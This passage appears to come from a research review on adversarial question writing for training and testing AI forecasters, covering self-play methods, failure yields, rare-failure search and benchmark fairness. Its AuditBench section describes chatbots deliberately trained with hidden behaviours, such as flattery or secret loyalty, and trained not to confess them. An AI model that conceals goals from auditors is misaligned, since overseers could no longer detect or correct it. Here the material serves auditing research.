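Other studies report larger gains, but only over untrained models or other adversarial methods. In the J-Zero experiments, Qwen3-4B's average score on tasks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. Its average on open-ended tasks such as creative writing rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7 for R-Zero. Chu and colleagues didn't train a solver on ordinary tasks scored by the same judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the adversarial part.

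J-Zero leads R-Zero partly because it uses a judge, which R-Zero lacks. The judge is a ready-made model that could already rate answers. The full method also keeps training the judge, but a version without this step still scored 52.7 on the checkable tasks. The gains were much smaller for a different solver, Llama-3.2-3B, whose score rose from 44.1 to 46.0.

Selvendran and Zhang compared their disagreement reward with one round of R-Zero. The average on three competition-maths benchmarks rose from 44.35 to 45.69, while the score on easier school problems fell by 0.6 points. But their method included an additional round of proposer training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. They didn't include a second round of ordinary R-Zero as a control. In Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, a second round added 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B. The differences are also small. The 1.2-point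 gain on MATH-500 amounts to six of its 500 problems.

For search agents, the gain depends heavily on the starting model. Wu and colleagues report that the standard method from Lu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 21.7 to 44.9, and that their own version of the method raised it to 49.4. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 39.4 and reached 47.1 with the standard method and 49.5 with theirs. Much of the base model's 23-point gain under the standard method may therefore have come from learning to use the search tool and answer in the required format, which ordinary questions could also teach.

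Wu and colleagues also tested the proposers separately, by having several models write questions and training a new solver on each set. Search-R1, a model already trained for search, was good at answering questions, but a solver trained on its questions did slightly worse than the untrained baseline. A solver trained on the questions Search-R1 wrote after proposer–solver training did better. This comes close to comparing targeted questions with ordinary ones, but Search-R1 produced 4,458 valid questions from 20,000 attempts before this training and 11,077 after it. The new solver may have improved because it had more than twice as many questions, rather than because they were better targeted.

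### Why the gains fade

With R-Zero, Qwen3-4B's score rose for three rounds, to about 49.1, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

One reason is that harder problems made the majority vote less reliable. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The first-round solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first batch of problems to 47% on the third, so the proposer did make the problems harder.

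Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In a second check with Gemini, 71% of the labels were correct when the smallest model began to get worse, while Qwen3-4B was still improving when only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that models also lose variety, or amplify their own biases, when they train only on text they generated.

The decline was worse when the proposer and solver shared parameters. Performance peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. In the third round, only 33% of the labels were correct, compared with 49% for separate models. This matters for forecasting because the question writer may be a copy of the target model. Standard R-Zero also starts with two copies of one model, but it trains them separately.

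R-Zero's repetition penalty and difficulty filter both helped. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's maths average was 49.1 with both in place, 45.8 without the penalty and 47.4 without the filter. Removing the filter also lowered its average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds another safeguard to R-Zero's loop by showing the proposer a few human-written examples.

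J-Zero kept improving through all ten of its rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. Chu and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to updating the judge. With a frozen judge, progress was similar for three rounds and then levelled off. The judge's training labels come from assumptions about which of two answers should be better. One assumption is that an answer assembled from solved subtasks beats one written in a single attempt. As judged by Claude Opus 4.8, this was right for only 21% of the pairs in the first round, but for about 70% to 80% in later ones. J-Zero improved despite the many wrong labels in the first round, perhaps because labels from another source were 88% correct in that round.

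Search questions, by contrast, had the most faults at the beginning. When Wu and colleagues ran the standard method, only 8.3% of early questions were valid. It slightly lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average score, from 35.1 to 34.7. Their own version, which gives the proposer a chain of real facts to work from, raised the score to 44.6.

### What carries over to forecasting

Forecasting resembles SPICE more than R-Zero, because the label comes from outside the model. In R-Zero, an error shared by most of the model's answers is treated as correct, which can't happen when the event's outcome sets the label. But a forecaster has less room to improve because some of the uncertainty is irreducible, whereas a solver that learns the right method may go from failing a maths problem every time to always solving it.

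Writing questions from old news, as Chandak and colleagues did, would apply SPICE's approach to forecasting without the wait for events to resolve. But a question writer rewarded for the target's failures would favour surprising outcomes, so the target would train disproportionately on events it had forecast wrongly. To avoid this, the writer would have to choose questions without access to the outcomes, for example by using only articles published before the events.

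Aiming for a 50% success rate can also favour questions decided by chance. A solver that gets a maths problem right half the time has shown that it can find the answer, but nobody can do better than 50% on a coin toss. If a target that answers yes or no predicts heads on half its attempts, half its answers will be correct whichever way the coin lands, so SPICE's formula would give that question the maximum reward.

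For a target that states probabilities, the variance argument takes a different form. Suppose its forecasts of an event are spread symmetrically around an average of p̄, the right probability is q, and training rewards low Brier scores. The average push on the forecasts is then proportional to

(variance of the forecasts) × (q − p̄).

Training needs both an error in the average forecast and variance among the individual forecasts. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% for a coin toss vary but have no average error, so the training updates cancel out over many tosses. If all the forecasts are 95% and the right probability is 70%, the error is large but the forecasts don't vary, so group-relative training doesn't change them. A question writer for this kind of training should therefore look for questions where the target's average forecast is far from the reference's and its individual forecasts vary.

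The Brier score removes one difficulty because it gives partial credit automatically. It can rank poor forecasts from better to worse, whereas wrong answers to a maths problem all score 0.

Grari and colleagues' method may work better when the target makes the same error every time. The target would learn to imitate the reference forecaster's probabilities on the questions where the two differ most. This avoids the delay and noise of outcomes, but the target would copy the reference's mistakes. Trainers would therefore still need some resolved questions to check the reference.

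## What happens when few failing questions turn up?

Suppose a question writer's yield, the share of its questions that turn out to be failing, drops from 40% to 2%. The target may have few correctable errors left, or the writer may be too weak to find the errors that remain. The remaining errors may also be so rare and unrelated that even a strong writer seldom finds one. Trainers would stop in the first case, improve the writer in the second and change how they search in the third, but they can't tell from the low yield alone which case they are in.

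### Planting errors for the writer to find

Trainers can test the question writer on forecasters whose errors they already know. They could take ten copies of the target forecaster and train each to be wrong about one kind of question. For example, one copy might put the chance of announced plans going ahead 20 percentage points too high. They could then count how many of the ten errors the question writer finds.

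How much a failed search proves depends on what share of errors the question writer usually finds. Suppose the trainers think there is a 50% chance that the target model has a particular error. If a writer that finds 90% of such errors searches for it and finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the writer finds only 10% of such errors, the chance falls only to 47%, and the trainers learn almost nothing from the search.

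In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on chatbots. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An investigating agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Even with that tool, the agent missed a behaviour that was known to be there in the other 42% of runs.

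Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Planted forecasting errors may likewise be easier to find than natural ones, especially those that have survived several rounds of the same writer's questions. Trainers should therefore plant errors of different sizes, including some confined to narrow subjects.

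An easier check is to run the writer against an old copy of the target. If the writer still gets a 40% yield there, it hasn't become worse, and the target has improved on the kinds of question the writer produces.

### Yields over many rounds

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) included a control much like this. Paid workers wrote statements about ten short passages, and a model predicted whether each statement followed from its passage. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model with a statement that other people could judge correctly. One group faced a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds, a second faced a model that never changed, and a third wrote without seeing any model.

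Writers fooled the retrained model less often, while their success rate against the unchanged model stayed roughly level. The decline therefore came from the model's improvement rather than from the writers running out of ideas. The final model still got only 84.4% right on a separate test written by experts, compared with 93.2% for people.

In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, ordinary statements produced a more accurate model than adversarial ones for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on statements aimed at its own latest version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. But each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and accuracy on other datasets didn't improve. R-Zero's solver, by contrast, got worse after three rounds, but it was trained on its own majority votes, whereas people had checked the labels that Wallace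 and colleagues used. EvoForesight used only one step of targeting, which may not have been enough to show either pattern.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how long contractors took to find failures in a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. After three rounds of retraining, the average time to find an injury the classifier missed rose from 20 minutes to 44. When contractors used a tool that suggested word changes, it rose from 13 minutes to 26.

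Random testing didn't detect this improvement. At every stage, the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could have halved without anyone noticing. Trainers of forecasters could similarly record how much computation it takes to find each confirmed failing question, which would keep rising after the random test results stopped changing.

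### Are the remaining errors scattered?

If the target still fails, trainers can sort its failures into kinds and count how many kinds appear only once. Suppose a random sample of users' questions contains 20 failures. They might fall into three kinds, with 12, 7 and 1 examples, or into 18 kinds, 17 of which appear once.

The number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures, is a standard estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. This gives 1/20, or 5%, in the first case and 17/20, or 85%, in the second. In the first case, a few hundred new questions in the two common categories could remove most of the problem. The second case resembles Christiano's slow case, in which each answer corrects only one error.

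Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this estimate to software bugs. They call it an upper bound because some bugs reported only once are actually common. The bound holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was too low 47% of the time.

The estimate also requires questions drawn at random from those users ask. A question writer that avoids repeating itself would produce many one-off failures even if the target had only a few broad weaknesses.

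The overlap between two writers' findings gives another estimate, using a method that software testers borrowed from ecology. If one writer finds 12 kinds of failure, another finds 10, and 6 of these were found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, of which they have found 16. If both found only one of the same kinds, the estimate is 120. The method assumes that the writers search independently. Two language models with similar training may overlook the same errors, which would make the estimate too low.

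### How much does a clean test prove?

If a model fails on a fraction ε of questions, random testing needs 1/ε questions on average to find the first failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth releasing.

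The chance of seeing no failures in n random questions is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

If a model's failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is about e^(−εn). This equals 5% when εn is about 3, so if a test finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people in which nobody suffers a particular side effect.

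If 3,000 random questions turn up no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A system that answers 100,000 questions a day, like the one in Christiano's example, could still fail on 100 of them. The medical guide also advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters here too, because if trainers recognise only half of the failing questions they see, the limit for n random questions doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

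The rule doesn't apply to questions that a writer chose, because it holds only if the target fails on the test questions as often as it fails on users' questions. Suppose the target fails on every question about drug approvals, which make up 1% of what users ask. A writer that asks 3,000 questions about sport and elections might find no failures. The rule would then give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, although the true rate is at least 1%. A writer that asked mostly about drug approvals could get a yield near 100% from the same target.

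Trainers can correct for the choice if they know how much more often they picked each kind of question than users ask it. Suppose half of 1,000 test questions are about drug approvals, and the target fails on 10 of those 500 and on 1 of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 1.1%. Weighting each group by its share of users' questions gives

0.01 × (10/500) + 0.99 × (1/500) ≈ 0.22%.

This weighting gives the right answer on average as long as every question the target could fail on has some chance of being selected. When a writer composes questions freely, the selection probabilities that the weighting needs aren't available, so trainers who want an overall failure rate should have the writer select from a pool of users' questions instead.

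### Searching for rare failures

Uesato and colleagues also showed how to find rare failures much faster. They used a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After training, a typical version of the body fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to reveal a pattern. Earlier versions had fallen more often, and the training records contained those falls.

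They trained a small network on the records to predict the probability of a fall from each starting position. Their search drew 10,000 random positions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the body fell. For the car, it chose among 1,000 random tracks. The table gives the median results for five trained agents per task.

| Task | Attempts per failure, random testing | Attempts per failure, guided search | Speed-up |
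|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Replaying the situations that had caused failures in training was less reliable. One of the five standing agents had learned to handle all of those situations but could still fall from other positions. Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure, because the search had to cover every kind of failure. For the standing task, estimating the rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 attempts with guided search and 510,000 without it.

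Trainers of forecasters could try the same approach by collecting questions on which earlier versions of the target did worse than a reference forecaster, training a predictor on them, and using it to choose from thousands of new questions. But a forecasting failure can only be estimated, whereas a simulator shows at once whether the body has fallen. The method also works only if the final model fails in similar ways to the weaker ones. Brown and colleagues' questions aimed at o1-mini were not much harder for other models, which suggests that this won't always be true.

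More recent work looks for rare answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives unacceptable answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling. This method could help measure how often a forecaster gives a wild answer, such as 99% on one attempt in a thousand when its usual answer is 60%. It wouldn't help with an error that the forecaster makes every time.

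Another approach is to extrapolate from a modest random sample to the far larger number of questions that users will ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for unwanted behaviour in chatbots. The extrapolation depends on future questions resembling past ones, which is less likely in forecasting because the news changes.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

As failing questions become rare, more of the apparent failures are mistakes. Suppose the trainers' comparison with a reference forecaster catches every failing question, but also flags 5% of the questions that the target answers well, perhaps because the reference was wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

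| Yield | Real failures | False alarms | Share of flagged questions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 30 | 93% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 9% |

The harm depends on how the trainers use the flagged questions. If they flag questions before the events resolve and train on the outcomes, the false alarms mostly waste effort. If they train the target to copy the reference, the target learns the reference's mistakes from the false alarms.

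Ordinary benchmarks have had this problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined older tests on which models already scored highly. On most of these tests, bad labels accounted for more than half of the remaining failures. But it would have been a mistake to dismiss all of those failures as noise, because on most tasks no leading model of the time got every question right even after the labels were cleaned.

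A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another reference forecaster, with independent errors, also wrongly flags 5%, then at a 2% yield about 20 real failures and 2 or 3 false alarms per 1,000 questions will pass both checks, so about 89% of the remaining questions will be real failures. The improvement will be smaller if the two forecasters share errors.

### Catching up with the professionals

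A target can also run out of failing questions because it now forecasts as well as its reference. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
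| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). For comparison, a team of all 274 bots, instead of the best ten, scored −12.08.

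Fewer questions are failing ones when the professionals' average lead is smaller. Suppose their expected lead is normally distributed across questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a question counts as failing when the lead is over 30 points. Then 31% of questions are failing ones at the average lead from the second quarter of 2025, compared with 7% at the summer 2026 lead. At the false-alarm rate used above, the share of flagged questions that are actually failing drops from 90% to 60%. The standard deviation and the 30-point threshold are invented, but any similar choice would produce the same fall.

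Some failing questions would remain even if the bots matched the professionals on average, because the bots can be worse on some questions and better on others. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A single target bot would also have more failing questions than a team of bots. The best individual bot scored −4.51 against the professional team that season, and in the summer four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

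Trainers could get a stronger reference by averaging the bots' and professionals' forecasts. If two forecasters have equal Brier scores but their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the average of their forecasts scores 0.01 better than either. Some of that improvement may come from information the target lacks.

Other comparisons with people support the same conclusion, though not everyone accepts them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* states its July 2026 conclusion in its title. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though that sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as finding that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not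 in the two rounds of 2026.

### Ways to find more failures

When few failing questions turn up, the best-supported remedy is to use a stronger model to write them. Using DeepSeek-R1 as the writer nearly doubled the number of inconsistencies that Brown and colleagues found. In *AuditBench*, varied prompts gave the largest gains. More searching also helps, with diminishing returns. When Uesato and colleagues let their search choose from ten times as many starting situations, it found failures 1.7 times faster in a driving task and 2.4 times faster in a standing task. But a stronger writer may also be better at producing faulty questions that pass the filters, so trainers should count only the failures that a second check confirms.

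The evidence for showing the writer the target's reasoning is mixed. Doing so helped Brown and colleagues on legal questions but not on two other subjects. In *AuditBench*, tools that gave access to the model's internal activations, rather than its written reasoning, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and made almost no difference on a harder one. After its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus listed reading a bot's reasoning on past questions among bot makers' best practices. The list was based on a survey, and Metaculus's spring 2026 report warns that bot makers often can't run controlled comparisons. Since providing the reasoning takes little effort, trainers could give it to the writer and see whether the writer finds more planted errors.

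Moving to new subjects is likely to turn up more failing questions, because training on one set of subjects may leave errors in others. In *AuditBench*, a search that began from a ready-made set of scenarios did slightly worse overall than ordinary chat, but it found different things. It detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, and a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, compared with 60. In Metaculus's spring round, the bots trailed the professionals on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but led on numerical ones. With only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, these results are at most a hint about where to look. Failures in a new subject matter only if people will ask the target about it.

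Asking questions with longer horizons is the least tested option. Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and those in the spring round did resolve within about five months. Forecasts about later years may well contain more correctable error, since gpt-oss-120b was less consistent about stock returns years ahead than about next-day returns. But confirming this requires waiting for the questions to resolve, and by the time a three-year question does, newer models will probably have replaced the model it was written for.

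## Do questions chosen because a model fails them make a fair test?

The better a question writer is at finding a forecaster's failures, the less the forecaster's score on those questions indicates its skill. Developers looking for weak spots should search where failures are common. To measure how often the forecaster goes wrong, or whether it beats a rival, they need questions chosen without regard to whether it fails them.

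Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, measured how much searching for failures changes the failure rate of AI assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. With random questions, 2.9% of the answers were unfaithful to the transcript or left out something important. The figure was 7.1% when the question writer used earlier failures to decide where to look next. The question set they published contains 1,047 failures among 3,009 entries, or 35%. None of these percentages measures how often someone using an assistant at work would get a bad answer.

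### Regression to the mean

Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will get about 100 wrong. If testers make a benchmark out of those 100, the model starts with a score of 0%, but it will get about 90 right when they ask the same questions again. A developer who had retrained the model in between might credit the training, even if the model was no more reliable than before. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time because luck contributed to the first result.

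A second try can separate luck from lasting errors. If the model always fails 50 of the questions and answers each of the others correctly 95% of the time, it will again get about 100 wrong on the first try, but it will get slightly less than half of those right on the second try, instead of 90%.

Retesting a model on questions it failed can't separate bad luck from persistent error if testers picked those questions after the events resolved, because the outcomes stay the same. A well-calibrated model will repeat its forecasts and get the same bad scores on the questions where it was unlucky.

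Selecting questions before they resolve avoids that problem, but random variation in the target's answers can still mislead testers. Suppose the target's forecast on each of 1,000 questions varies randomly around 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reference forecaster says 60% on every question. About 23 of the target's forecasts will exceed 80% by chance, and those will average 84%. A question writer would report 23 large gaps, but new forecasts on the same questions would average 60%. Testers can easily correct for this by discarding the forecasts they used for selection and asking the target again.

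The same effect distorts leaderboards, where people select models rather than questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the 79.2% scored by the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Selection also tends to inflate the result when a developer tries ten versions of a forecaster and reports the best score.

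### The model that the questions were aimed at

Choosing questions because a model fails them is unfair to that model, even when chance plays no part in its failures. In the following example, the testers start with 1,000 questions and keep the 100 that model A fails. Each model would fail the same questions again if it were retested.

| Model | Questions failed | Failed by A as well | Score on all 1,000 | Score on A's 100 failures |
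|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 200 | 60 | 80% | 40% |

A and B are equally good, but B appears far better. C is worse than both and still beats A.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this pattern in real tests of language understanding and common sense. They filtered four question sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. A model with the same pretrained base as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

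The ranking of the other models also depended on the adversary. On one set, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. With the models so close together, a few questions could change their order. Stronger adversaries also made the comparison depend more on questions whose labels people had disagreed about. A forecasting test built this way could also fill up with questions whose resolutions are disputed.

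Brown and colleagues' inconsistency-seeking questions generally worked on weaker forecasters too, but the o1-mini exception suggests that forecasting tests can have the same bias.

A filter based on one model can also leave questions too easy for another. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38% of the time without seeing the question, against 25% by chance. Ovcharov showed it each set of options eight times in shuffled order and dropped the questions it got right five times or more. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku's accuracy without the question fell to 20%, but GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, still got 52% right without the question. Developers who use one model to remove forecasting questions with giveaway wording may therefore leave in clues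 that a stronger model can use.

### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

By 2021, models had reached or passed human scores on many language benchmarks, and some researchers responded by collecting only examples that current models got wrong. Bowman and Dahl objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that such examples are "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark". Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up entirely of its own errors, however good it was otherwise.

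They also worried about incentives. Like model B, a new model could top the leaderboard by making different errors from the adversary's rather than fewer, because the test leaves out the questions that would reveal its errors. A developer could aim for this by avoiding the adversary's training data. And since the filter removes questions the adversary answers well, the test no longer checks whether a new model can answer them.

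Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented *Dynabench*, a platform of the kind that Bowman and Dahl criticised, on which people write examples to fool a model. They accepted that the examples could be unnatural and too dependent on the chosen model. In response, they proposed using several different models as adversaries, continuing to test on examples from earlier rounds, and combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones so that the results cover both average and worst cases. They conceded that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet, but assumed that a group of good current models would be a reasonable substitute.

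Phang and colleagues' results, published later that year, support Bowman and Dahl on rankings. Phang and colleagues thought that using several adversaries might make the tests less unfair to any one model, but that it would cost more and wouldn't resolve disputed labels. They also advised against using the adversary's own score to judge a test's difficulty.

The two sides disagreed less about what to do next. Bowman and Dahl wanted better ordinary tests, along with occasional competitions in which people attack several models and compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each. Khairy and colleagues have since done something similar by running their search separately against three assistants. It found failures in 5.2% of answers from GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 15.3% from GPT-4.1-mini. Searching against each assistant separately is fairer than giving all three the questions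 that one of them failed. However, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, which may have favoured the closely related GPT-5.2-chat.

The same design would suit forecasters. Testers could give a question writer an equal budget against each forecaster and count the questions that each one is confirmed to fail. The count would rank the forecasters by how easily that writer can find questions they fail, and this ranking may differ from their ranking on the questions people actually ask.

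### Humanity's First Exam

Recent benchmarks still select questions that models fail, some more strictly than others. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a strict case, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers removed any question that an AI answered correctly during testing, which made low initial scores almost certain.

Google researchers used a looser rule for Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models can reliably answer questions that are easy for people. They gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and required at least one error (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They also wanted errors that would look absurd coming from an advanced model. They used each accepted question as the seed for a family of four similar prompts. The exam has 136 families, or 544 prompts, and the researchers keep 432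 private, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, even though the questions were chosen because models had failed them. A question needed only one error in 20 tries to be chosen, and one that all five models answer correctly 97% of the time has a 46% chance of producing at least one. The models could therefore have failed many of the seeds by chance and passed them later.

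The main score counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four prompts correctly every time. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. If a model has four tries at each prompt, it must give 16 correct answers to pass a family, so with a 3% error rate and errors scattered at random, it would pass only 61% of families. The higher actual figure means the errors were concentrated in about 19 of the 136 families, where the models got roughly a fifth of the answers wrong. Kelly and colleagues also found that errors were concentrated by type of task, with 73% of wrong answers involving visual perception. The repeated tries exposed lasting weaknesses that a single score of 97% would have hidden.

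Results on these questions don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose seeds that models had failed in surprising ways. The filter used two Gemini models, two Claude models and one GPT model, so the exam may slightly favour models whose errors differ from theirs. Rojas reports that people can submit more questions that current models get wrong to a public contest until December 15, and that the winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam. Scores on those versions won't be directly comparable with today's.

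Running a forecaster repeatedly on the same question measures only its consistency. A forecaster that always gives 90% for events that happen 70% of the time would look perfectly reliable by this measure.

### Choosing questions for information

Testers can also choose questions that best distinguish between models, whether or not the models fail them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, did this for coding agents that find and repair security flaws in software. They used item response theory, the method behind adaptive exams such as the GRE. It models the chance that an agent with ability θ solves a task as

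P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

where β is the task's difficulty and α is how sharply it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. The information that one attempt gives about ability is α²P(1 − P). For the same α, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of solving is as informative as five that it has a 95% chance of solving. A task that it almost always fails is just as uninformative as one it almost always solves.

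SecProbe starts with 150 tasks. After each batch, it estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, then looks for an ability level with many agents but little information from the tasks so far. It selects tasks of matching difficulty or has other agents write them. Luo and colleagues define the information gap at each level as the share of agents near that level divided by the total information from the tasks. Their target was to cut the largest gap to 30% of its initial size.

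SecProbe reached the target with 244 accepted tasks, compared with 328 for writing tasks at random and 346 for writing them all at once without feedback. All three methods began with the same 150 tasks, so SecProbe needed 94 new ones and random writing needed 178. But SecProbe chooses tasks specifically to close this gap, so it was likely to have an advantage on this measure.

A test on new agents is more convincing. Luo and colleagues used six models to build the task pool and estimate the difficulties, then tested three others, each with two sets of agent software. Every test began with the same 20 tasks and drew more from a pool of 353. The goal was to estimate an agent's ability with a typical error of no more than 0.15 relative to the estimate from the whole pool. Choosing the most informative task each time took 140 tasks, 23% fewer than the 181 needed with random choice. A fixed order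 took 194. The experiment doesn't test whether results on the full pool are a good guide to performance in real security work.

The ability estimate accounts for task difficulty, so an agent doesn't lose credit for receiving harder tasks. A raw pass rate doesn't make this adjustment. The best agent fully repaired 28.33% of the 353 tasks. That figure depends on which tasks SecProbe added and isn't an estimate of the share of real flaws the agent could repair.

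Forecasting would need a different statistical model because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a bad score, so a question can look difficult because of its outcome alone. SecProbe also needs results from one batch before it chooses the next, and many forecasts take months to resolve. Testers could still choose questions on which two forecasters disagree widely, to help determine which is better from fewer outcomes.

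### Fairer tests for forecasters

Testers can measure how bad a weakness is the same way trainers confirm it, by asking fresh questions in the category where the target failed. To avoid waiting for new events to resolve, they can split existing questions at random, using one half to find weak categories and the other to measure them. Xu and colleagues split leaderboard questions this way and ranked models on one half. The top model's score on that half differed from its score on the other by 2.38 points on average, and their statistical correction reduced the difference to 0.73. Splitting makes the measurement less precise, because halving the number of questions makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) separated selection from measurement in another way, by running trials to find benchmarks that weren't too easy or too hard for its models and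 excluding those trials from the main analysis.

Testers who want to compare forecasters can use some models to select the questions and report scores only for others. The selecting models then have no fair score, and any model that resembles them is still at a disadvantage. Using several selecting models reduces that disadvantage but takes more compute.

The simplest way to measure overall quality is to score a random sample alongside the failure-seeking questions and report the two results separately. Chen and colleagues in effect used only a random sample when they switched off EvoForesight's targeting to compare forecasting systems. But random samples become less efficient as models improve. Bowman and Dahl point out that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions.

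Testers can also use a deliberately uneven sample and weight each category by its share of users' questions, as in the drug-approval example. The result then depends on which users' questions set the weights. Suppose a test has 500 questions about announced plans and 500 about other subjects. Plans are the subject of 10% of the questions from a news site's readers and 60% of the questions from an investor. The table gives invented Brier scores for two forecasters.

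| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plans | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Other questions | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Unweighted average | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Weighted for the news site | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Weighted for the investor | 0.200 | 0.172 |

The unweighted average favours B, but A is the better choice for the news site.

Reweighting reduces precision as well. If scores vary equally in both categories, the news site's estimate from these 1,000 questions is only as precise as one from about 610 random questions. The testers also need to draw questions at random within each category, because the weights can't correct for a writer that picked the hardest ones within it.

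### Is there a natural population of forecasting questions?

Reweighting requires a target population of questions, and forecasting has no obvious one. Bowman and Dahl noted a similar problem in language tests, where questions collected from real users reflect the product those people were using and what they thought it could do. If people don't expect a forecasting system to handle five-year questions, a sample of its past questions will contain few of them.

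Other sources of questions have their own biases. Polymarket lists questions that people want to bet on, tournaments favour questions that resolve soon, and automatic pipelines depend on what newspapers cover.

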